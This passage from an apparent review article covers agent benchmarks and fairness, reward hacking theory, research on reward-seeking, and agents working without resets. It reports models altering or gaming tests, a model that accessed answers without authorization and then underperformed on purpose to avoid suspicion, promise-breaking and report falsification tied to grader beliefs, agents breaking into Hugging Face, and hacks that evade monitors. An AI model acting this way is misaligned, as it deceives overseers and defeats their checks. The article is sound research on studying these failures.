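score = (agent's return − random return) / (oracle's return − random return)

The score places an agent's return, the total reward in an episode, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an oracle scores 1. The oracle is a program written for the task, with access to exact positions and a route planner. If random play earns 2, the oracle earns 10 and the agent earns 6, the score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. The score can differ from the success rate because an agent can earn reward without finishing the task. The PPO agents, for example, had an overall score of 0.287 and a success rate of 19.6%.

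Each agent plays 25 layouts of every task at every level, for a total of 3,700 episodes. The table shows four of the 31 configurations. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-4B trained to imitate 250,000 oracle actions.

| Category | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Original Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.568 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| Planning | 0.557 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.313 |
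| Reasoning | 0.445 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Memory | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Generalization | 0.350 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Multi-agent | 0.348 | 0.150 | 0.432 | 0.134 |
| **Overall** | **0.447** | **0.309** | **0.287** | **0.228** |

The fine-tuned model leads overall and in four categories, GPT-5 mini leads in generalization, and PPO leads in multi-agent tasks. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the original model's overall score but hardly changed its generalization score, as one would expect from imitating solutions to particular kinds of puzzle.

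GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO is too small to mean much. PPO's 95% confidence interval (0.21 to 0.37) includes GPT-5 mini's score. The overall score also weights each category equally, so the three generalization tasks together count as much as the nine planning tasks. If every task counted equally, GPT-5 mini would score about 0.301 and PPO about 0.295.

The harness mattered much more than this gap. Berseth tested the Qwen models with one harness that asked for an action immediately and another that asked for a few sentences of reasoning first. Reasoning multiplied scores by 3 to 10. When the original Qwen3.5-4B read the text grid, reasoning raised its score from 0.023 to 0.228. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.447 and 0.444 with the two harnesses, so it no longer needed to reason in writing to choose a good action.

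With reasoning, the same model scored 0.228 on text grids and 0.181 on English descriptions. Berseth suggests that compact grids suit spatial reasoning better, but the model may have scored lower on the English descriptions because they gave it less information. In the published example, the English version gives only a rough direction and distance for each object and leaves out the inner walls, which the grid shows.

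### Is the comparison fair?

Berseth acknowledges that the agents didn't have matched computing, supervision or observations. The differences are large:

| | PPO | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before Agentick | None | General pretraining | General pretraining |
| Practice on Agentick | 2 million steps per task and level | 250,000 examples of oracle actions | None |
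| Separate policies | 148 | 1 | 1 |
| Told the objective in words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sees | The last four images, small and grey | The current text grid | The current text grid |

PPO trained a new policy for each of the 148 combinations of task and level, so no PPO agent had to recognize which game it was playing. PPO also received extra rewards for progress during training. At 500,000 steps, it scored 0.226 with them and 0.074 without them. In the multi-agent tasks, the other players follow fixed scripts, so a policy that trains against them for 2 million steps can learn their habits. PPO's lead in those tasks may not carry over to unfamiliar partners or opponents.

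In other respects, PPO's task was harder. It started with no information about what a key is, and it had to find the keys and doors in an 84-by-84 greyscale image, even though some tasks depend on matching colors. Giving PPO the arrays of numbers instead would have tested its decisions more directly by removing the need for vision.

The language models had no practice, and their harness discarded everything from earlier steps. GPT-5 mini's prompt didn't show that it had just walked into a dead end, while PPO could at least compare the last four images. Each response was limited to 100 tokens. The prompt included an instruction to reply with only the number of an action, and the reasoning version then added an instruction to reason step by step first.

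The memory category's name is a poor guide to what an agent needs to score well. A language model with no history shouldn't be able to repeat a sequence it saw earlier, but the fine-tuned model, which also sees only the current grid, has the best score in the category. In one of the four memory tasks, the agent must pass up nearby decoys for a distant goal, which seems to require little memory.

The commercial models tested were also the cheap ones (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). All three scored zero on five reasoning tasks at the hard level. Berseth concludes from this that prompting alone can't produce systematic search and state tracking. The experiment can't support such a broad claim, because it used small models, limited them to short answers and gave them no memory. Results on another set of grid games suggest that these restrictions matter a lot.

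### BALROG and ARC-AGI-3

BALROG (2024) adds text and image interfaces to six games that RL researchers already used, including TextWorld and NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. Berseth lists it as open to language models and vision-language models but not RL agents, even though an RL agent could play the original games. In 2024 even the best models struggled with the longer games, but those models are now several generations old, so we can't infer much about current agents from that result.

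ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, has 135 turn-based games and is open to both kinds of agent. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of legal actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level. To set the baseline, about 500 members of the public played games they had not seen before. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

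This measure combines the two traditions. Like an RL benchmark, it counts the experience an agent needs to learn a new game, but the agent must learn during the test. Pretrained models have an advantage because the measure doesn't count experience from before the test. PPO could be tested this way, but its score would be close to zero if it needed millions of steps to learn a level that people finish in far fewer.

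At launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Smaller models were far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.82%. Testing only small models would have greatly underestimated what LLM agents could do, which is a good reason not to generalize from Agentick's three cheap models.

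The harness had a similarly large effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares two harnesses for a model released in September. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
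|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort setting. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote its own map readers and search programs for each game, so an LLM agent with suitable tools can search systematically without further training.

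OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed in July about which test set-up is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a set-up that didn't keep the model's reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard set-up without provider-specific features.

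Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A customer will use the features the provider offers and wants to know how well the whole system works, while a researcher comparing models wants to change only the model. Even a common harness isn't neutral, though, because discarding the reasoning hurts a model more if it was trained to rely on it. ARC Prize now publishes both results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with a provider adapter.

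LLM agents have also done well in ARC-AGI-3's open competition, where entries run with limited time and hardware and no internet access. ARC Prize reports that the leading entry in June was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with nine hours on one graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. During the test, it learns only through these files and its context, without a learned exploration policy. However, one of the selected entries used weights trained before the test by RL on earlier trajectories.

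ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Once an agent finds a rule in a game, it can rely on that rule, but it can't rely on a website staying the same or a customer giving the right account number.

### What a success rate certifies

Even if a benchmark gave both kinds of agent equal conditions, a high success rate could come from a simpler ability than the one its designers meant to test.

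*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) showed this for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that many papers on training LLM agents use. A typical task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Chen and Chen wrote a script that searches places in a fixed order, based on where such objects usually were in the training games. At each place it checks only whether the object is there, and when it finds the object, it carries out a fixed sequence such as take, clean and place. The script solved all 134 games in the unseen test set, while the expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3%.

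At every step, trained agents receive a list of permitted actions along with the description of the room, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only if the bowl is in cabinet 4. A version of the script that read only this list, and not the description, also solved every game.

Chen and Chen then changed what agents could see and what their actions did. The table compares the script that reads descriptions with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL. A dash means the script was not run on that test.

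| Condition | Script | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 100% | 91.8% |
| Descriptions emptied | – | 74.6% |
| False "take" actions added to the list | 100% | 83.6% |
| Both changes | – | 23.9% |
| 30% of object manipulations silently fail | 33.6% | 87.3% |
| Correct hint about the object's location | – | 99.3% |
| False hint about the object's location | – | 64.9% |

The model can evidently get the information it needs from either the descriptions or the list, and it fails mostly when both are missing. Its result of 91.8% therefore doesn't show that it reads the descriptions. Its behavior also depends little on whether its actions work. When an action failed silently, the model repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases.

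But the model does more than follow a routine like the script's. A task with three manipulations has only a 0.7³ = 34% chance of avoiding a silent failure, which is about how often the script succeeded. The model succeeded 87.3% of the time because it usually discovered the failure later, when the next action it needed wasn't available. Discovering it late added an average of 7.4 steps. The false hints also partly test trust, since it's sensible to look first where the user says the object is. The model's weakness is that it often failed to recover after finding nothing there.

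These tests have limits. Each model played each game once. None had encountered false lists or silent failures in training, and a model trained on such games might learn to handle them. ALFWorld also puts objects in unusually predictable places, so a similar script might do much worse elsewhere. Even so, if a short script can solve a benchmark perfectly, success on it doesn't show that an agent understands its surroundings.

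One could test an agent's understanding directly by asking it questions. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had agents complete tasks in text games and then take a quiz on where objects were, how rooms connected and which doors were locked. When the agents kept their full history, GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of tasks and answered 50.2% of questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed fewer tasks (34.4%) but answered more questions correctly (58.6%).

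Because of how answers are scored, this result may not cleanly separate what an agent can do from what it knows. If an agent never saw the evidence for an answer, the correct response is that the question can't be answered. An agent that fails early and sees less of the house will get more of these questions, which may be easier. This could explain part of Qwen3-32B's advantage.

### What a fair test should report

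No single set of conditions is fair for every purpose, so the organizers of a shared benchmark should publish the conditions along with the scores. These should include whether an agent started from scratch or from a pretrained model, and whether that model had trained on the same or similar games. Outsiders often can't check what a commercial model was trained on, but organizers can reduce the problem by testing on new games that they keep private.

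The benchmark should also report each agent's score after several amounts of *interaction*, starting at zero. On Agentick's scale, an untrained PPO policy that plays at random scores about 0. PPO reached 0.226 after 500,000 steps per task and level and 0.287 after 2 million, while GPT-5 mini has a single point, 0.309 at zero steps. Nobody can tell from this how a language model would do after the same practice as PPO. Training one with RL on Agentick would fill that gap, and letting one keep a record of its earlier attempts would show how much it can learn without new weights. Examples from an oracle need a separate count, because they show the agent a good action instead of making it find one. (GEM's comparison of training algorithms holds more of this constant, since all its agents start from language models.)

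*Computing* is harder to put on one scale. Training PPO took about 150 GPU-hours, while evaluating GPT-5 mini cost about $180 in fees. Neither figure includes GPT-5 mini's pretraining, the cost of which its developer spreads over all of the model's uses. If a report lists the resources used to prepare an agent for the benchmark separately from those used to run it, readers can work out the total for any number of tasks.

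The ARC-AGI-3 results show that the *harness* should count as part of the tested system, so evaluators should publish the prompt, the tools, the form of observation and what the agent can remember. Running each model in both a common harness and its developer's preferred one shows how much its score depends on the harness. The comparison should also include a simple script, because random play, which Agentick uses as its zero point, wouldn't have exposed the problem with ALFWorld.

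Measuring *reliability* requires repeated runs of the same task instance. Agentick's 25 episodes per task and level use 25 different layouts, so they don't show whether an agent that solved a layout once would solve it again. An agent that succeeds on 60% of layouts may solve the same 60% every time, or it may have a 60% chance on each. Over eight runs per layout, the first agent would solve 60% of layouts every time, but the second would solve only about 1.7% (0.6⁸) every time. An RL agent also needs to be trained several times, because training runs with different random starts can produce policies of very different quality. Agentick's confidence intervals cover only variation between test episodes.

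A benchmark score has to count reruns whether they go well or badly. Zeng and colleagues used a harness called Schema, in which the model writes a game's rules as a program and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on ARC-AGI-3's public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test. But they used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The harness probably explains most of the gain, but a user should expect a lower score from a single attempt.

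Repeated runs are expensive, which may be why benchmarks often leave them out. One evaluation of GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter cost between $17,000 and $24,000, so eight would cost at least $136,000. Repeating a random sample of the games would cost much less and give a rough estimate of how often the agent fails at something it has already done.

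## Why do some trained agents pursue the reward instead of the task?

A coding agent's reward usually depends on a measurement, such as whether the tests pass. The developer wants a working program, but a faulty program can also pass the tests. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designer intended.

Suppose an agent can either try to repair a program or alter its tests, and it receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Trying to repair the program fixes it and passes the tests 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. Altering the tests always earns a reward of 1 but leaves the program broken. An agent that maximizes measured reward will therefore always alter the tests.

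The agent gradually learns to alter the tests during training. If it alters them in 1% of its attempts, its average measured reward is 0.604. Altering the tests then has an advantage of 0.396 and honest repair has an advantage of −0.004, so the policy gradient makes altering more likely. This effect is about 25 times stronger when the agent alters the tests in half of its attempts, because it then samples that action far more often.

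| Attempts that alter the tests | Measured reward | Programs actually fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.604 | 59.4% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.96 | 6% |
| 99% | 0.996 | 0.6% |

GRPO does the same within a single group. Suppose one of eight attempts passes by altering the tests, and four of the seven honest attempts also pass. Each pass gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29, so the honest attempts average about −0.11.

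The algorithm is working correctly in these cases, and a more efficient one would only reach the bad policy sooner. Poor coverage gives some protection, since RL can't reinforce a hack the model never tries. But a hack the model tries once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times in a run of 100 million attempts, which is about the size of Reflection AI's.

Some hacks exploit a weak checker without tampering with it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models inductive reasoning tasks, which asked for the logical rule behind a set of examples. The checker tested only whether an answer labelled the examples correctly. Models trained with RL stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label, which is like answering "2, 4 and 8 are in, 3 and 5 are out" when the rule is "even numbers".

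### Why penalties can hide the problem

One remedy is a monitor that looks for altered tests and sets the reward to 0 when it finds them. If the monitor catches a fraction q of them, altering the tests earns 1 − q on average. When honest repair works 60% of the time, it earns more than altering the tests only if q is above 0.4. On a harder task, where honest repair works 5% of the time, q must be above 0.95. The incentive to hack is therefore greatest on the tasks the agent is worst at.

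The monitor's errors also change what the agent learns. Suppose there are two ways to alter the tests, and the monitor always catches one and never the other. Training eliminates the first and reinforces the second. The developer sees detected hacks fall to zero, but the actual number of hacks rises.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT lets the model learn from it but confines the change to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments, this could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

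### When is an imperfect reward safe?

A developer might hope for a measured reward that is imperfect but that no agent can exploit. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a reward exists. They call the measured reward a *proxy* for the true one. A proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In symbols, no two policies π and π′ satisfy both

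J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected return.

Their theorem shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if both rank all policies in the same way. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to learn from, and if the true reward is constant, all policies are equally good. An unhackable proxy is therefore useful only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

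The theorem assumes that rewards depend on states and actions, so the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. This linearity makes the condition very strict. For example, suppose an agent can make a full repair, a partial repair or no repair.

| Result | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 1 | 1 |
| Partial repair | 0.5 | 0.6 |
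| No repair | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three results correctly and only slightly overvalues partial repairs, but it is still hackable. An agent that makes a full repair 55% of the time and otherwise no repair earns 0.55 on both measures. An agent that always makes a partial repair earns 0.6 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. Switching from the first agent to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

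If the agent had to choose one result and always produce it, this proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies, and also for any finite set of stochastic ones. These results are little help with a language model, which samples its outputs from probabilities that can vary continuously. They also show that a developer usually can't make a proxy unhackable by leaving terms out of the true reward or by ignoring small differences between outcomes.

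The example also suggests that the definition is too strict for practical use. An agent that fully optimized this proxy would make a full repair every time, which is exactly what the developer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar criticism and proposes a definition based on a *reference policy*, such as the model before RL. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best according to the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

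J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

The correlation requirement rules out rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, even though optimizing that would also do harm. Because of the threshold, a disappointing result doesn't count as hacking if the agent still does at least as well as before.

By this definition, the proxy for repairs is safe, but the reward for passing tests isn't. If the reference policy alters the tests in 1% of attempts, the correlation between measured and true reward is about 0.98, but maximizing the measured reward still cuts the true reward from 0.594 to 0. The two rewards differ only when the agent alters the tests. The correlation is high because the reference policy rarely does this, but training makes it common.

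The new definition makes positive guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected proxy does no worse than the reference policy.

### Hacking the reward and seeking it

These theorems concern only an agent's behavior, whatever its cause. An agent might alter tests out of a habit that training happened to reinforce, or because it has worked out how its grader scores attempts. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions based on what the agent believes its grader will reward. The grader can be an automated test, another model or a monitor.

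| | Ignores what the grader rewards | Acts on what it believes the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the intended task** | Repairs the program because the user asked | Repairs the program because it expects the grader to check |
| **Hacks the reward** | Skips difficult tests out of habit | Finds out what the grader checks and satisfies only that |

The two agents in the top row behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing, but differ when the grader is absent or mistaken. Extra training on good behavior may not separate them, since both already get full reward.

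Some models refer to the grader in their written reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for such reasoning in two training checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3. On tests chosen to bring it out, the checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so checking only the written reasoning probably misses some cases. The paper also describes a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

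In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

Such models do not necessarily want reward for its own sake. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would take direct control of its reward if it could. They think o3 wants to solve the task at all costs, and only in certain coding contexts. But they expect that RL could make more capable models at least partly seek whatever training selects for, with similar dangers. Højmark and colleagues leave this question aside. Their definition covers both a model that values approval as an end and one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

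RL might produce reward-seeking because reward-seeking works in so many environments. A trick for skipping tests in one programming language helps only in that language, while working out what the grader checks can raise the reward in almost any environment. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the RL environments have to be before it dominates. Making the reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The model shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in real training.

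### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To distinguish the two agents in the top row of the table, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes the grader rewards and measure whether its behavior changes to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognize it as a test.

They instead use *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which some invented fact is true. The researchers then train the tested model to predict the text of these documents, and it learns to treat the fact as real. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI model acting on this information, because the tested model could otherwise imitate what it had read.

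One difficulty remains. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may simply have inferred that users like this style too. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with somebody else. They train two copies of the model:

1. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite.
2. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed.

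If both copies follow the grader, an aim of serving users can't explain the result. The styles are deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The test also sets the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against fictional EU regulations.

The measure of reward-seeking compares how often the two copies use a style:

gap = logit(rate if the grader prefers it) − logit(rate if the grader prefers the opposite)

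Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Odds are useful when a style is already very common. An increase from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about four.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader for the model trained to please users. They think the training worked poorly on this model, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

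### What capability training did to o3

They then tested four checkpoints from an RL run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

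Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

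| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the model believed the grader rewarded completion, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

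The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had learned from any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the lying. The model's honesty therefore depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, when its leadership's wish for honesty should have been enough.

The researchers also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks where editing the test files was rewarded. On one style and the short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than editing them. The Kimi result is weaker evidence, though Redwood had independently noticed less reward-seeking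 in that model.

### The failed replication in Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from one RL run, and few outsiders can repeat it because companies rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training. The developer of Olmo 3, however, published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce the effect with these models, made during a training course, did not succeed.

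This is evidence that RL with checkable rewards doesn't always increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 finding. The two models went through different RL training, and o3's may have offered more opportunities to gain reward by modelling the grader. The method could also have failed to detect a real effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. It would be useful to train an Olmo model to please its grader and check whether the same documents reveal this.

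RL does seem to affect a related behavior in the Olmo family, which is how often a model mentions that it might be under evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter models that differ only in about three additional weeks of RL, and the model with more RL mentioned this roughly twice as often. A model has to suspect that something is grading it before it can seek the grader's approval, but the suspicion alone doesn't make it seek approval.

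### Measuring why a trait spreads

Both experiments compare a model before and after training, so they can show that a trait became more common but not why. In the coding example, suppose the agent's reasoning mentions the grader in 10% of honest attempts and 60% of attempts that alter the tests. If the share of attempts that alter the tests rises from 10% to 90%, the share that mention the grader rises from 15% to 55%. This happens even if mentioning the grader has no effect on the reward, because mentions are more common in attempts that alter the tests, and altering the tests does affect the reward.

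Protecting the test files would remove the incentive to alter the tests, which caused the rise in the model's thoughts about the grader. A researcher who saw only the rise might conclude that training favored such thoughts, and penalize them. That would leave the incentive in place and might just teach the model to stop mentioning the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026 with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for describing the training pressures behind a change in how common a trait is. It aims to replace mostly qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that researchers can measure and compare. The toy example above shows the kind of distinction this requires, but it isn't the framework's own formula.

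Apollo Research tested the framework across several RL pipelines and reports that the results supported it, which makes it a more credible account of changes during RL. The tests don't settle whether ordinary capability training produces reward-seeking, because that depends on the pressures in a particular run. Similar measurements of the o3 and Olmo 3 runs might show why one model came to favor its grader and the other apparently didn't.

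### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

Developers can also try to make the reward harder to hack. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Anthropic, October 2026), Rosu and Wang trained a language model to audit other models. The auditor questions a target model over many turns and reports any concerning behavior it finds. In most of their experiments, they planted a hidden behavior in the target's instructions, so they knew what the auditor should find.

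The first two rewards scored one investigation at a time. One rated how concerning the findings were, using ordinary production models as targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with planted behaviors. The auditors learned to hack both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established. The auditor trained on the first reward often pressured its target into confessing, and the one trained on the second became aggressive and manipulative.

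Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and this reward was more robust. A likely reason is that an unsupported claim is easier to spot next to an investigation that gathered real evidence. Differences in difficulty between targets can't be the only reason, since GRPO's baseline already corrects for them. But a judge that consistently prefers confident writing will still prefer it in a comparison, so this reward can still be hacked.

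Comparisons alone also don't prevent false alarms. An auditor that always reports a hidden problem is never wrong to do so if every target has one, but it is wrong half the time if half the targets are harmless. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare, and in their best set-up these made up half of each training batch.

| Measure | Trained Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
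|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. Its realism had risen from 4.6, although realism wasn't rewarded separately. Haiku is a smaller model than Opus, so the gain from training is substantial. The best auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and treating the target's answers as data. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviors came from finetuning.

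### Rewarding good traits directly

The auditors' reward measured performance on one job. In another 2026 study, OpenAI rewarded traits that it wants in every job, such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction and willingness to admit uncertainty. It wrote realistic conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering that put these traits under pressure, and added a small amount of this data to an otherwise realistic RL run. The resulting model scored better than a model trained with the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behavior.

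OpenAI hasn't published the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, created their own data and trained open models on it with GRPO. Each run had 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts in all. On GPT-OSS-20B, they reproduced the main results. The traits improved in areas outside the training data, scores on alignment benchmarks rose, and the model better resisted prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

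The effect was much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling 2 Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested separately, so it is unclear how well the method would work on current frontier models without OpenAI's data.

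Benchmarks also can't fully distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that has learned that graders reward honesty. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and would have looked fairly trustworthy if tested only under that belief. Resisting a harmful persona is somewhat better evidence, because the prompt encourages behavior contrary to the training. A more direct test would apply the contrastive documents to a model trained on beneficial traits and check whether it stays honest when it believes its grader prefers a finished task.

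## Which failures of deployed agents do theory and benchmarks cover?

In training and on most benchmarks, an agent starts every task fresh. A deployed agent often works through several tasks in the same session, and its conversation, notes and files carry over. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this carryover by running ordinary benchmark tasks in sequence, with the tasks and graders unchanged.

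On GAIA2, a simulated smartphone with email, contacts and a calendar, an agent did up to 20 tasks in one session. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues, it did up to 40 in one session. Before each issue, the harness restored the code to the right starting version, but the agent kept its conversation and its home folder. On GAIA2, everything carried over from one task to the next, including any appointment the agent had wrongly deleted.

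DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate was on average 5.9 percentage points lower than when it did each task alone, and the drop was similar on all three sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 points of its usual average, and GPT-5.4 within 0.3. This difference between the models was hard to predict from ordinary testing, because all three had scored between 50% and 54% on SWE-Bench Pro when they did each issue alone.

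Froger and colleagues ran each GAIA2 task five times and each SWE-Bench Pro issue three times, and measured the share that the agent solved every time. This share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, even where the average score didn't. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. The average doesn't show whether an agent solves the same issues in every run.

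Some failures come from tools that agents make for themselves. In one GAIA2 session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent kept the script in its home folder and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

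All three models also wrote 20 to 60% fewer tokens per task. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. Some of the reduction was sensible, because an agent that has just fixed a bug in a program doesn't need to explore it again. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 skipped familiar files without losing accuracy. DeepSeek v4 Pro instead made broad edits early and changed existing test files about ten times as often as it did in isolation.

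The agents did worse when the harness kept more of the history, as earlier work on context rot would suggest. When the models worked through SWE-Bench Pro tasks in sequence, every model scored lower with a million-token limit, which let a session retain up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, than with a 200,000-token limit. With the larger limit, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower in sequence than in isolation. A 32,000-token limit also hurt performance, because the agents had to keep regenerating what the summaries had dropped.

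### Training without resets

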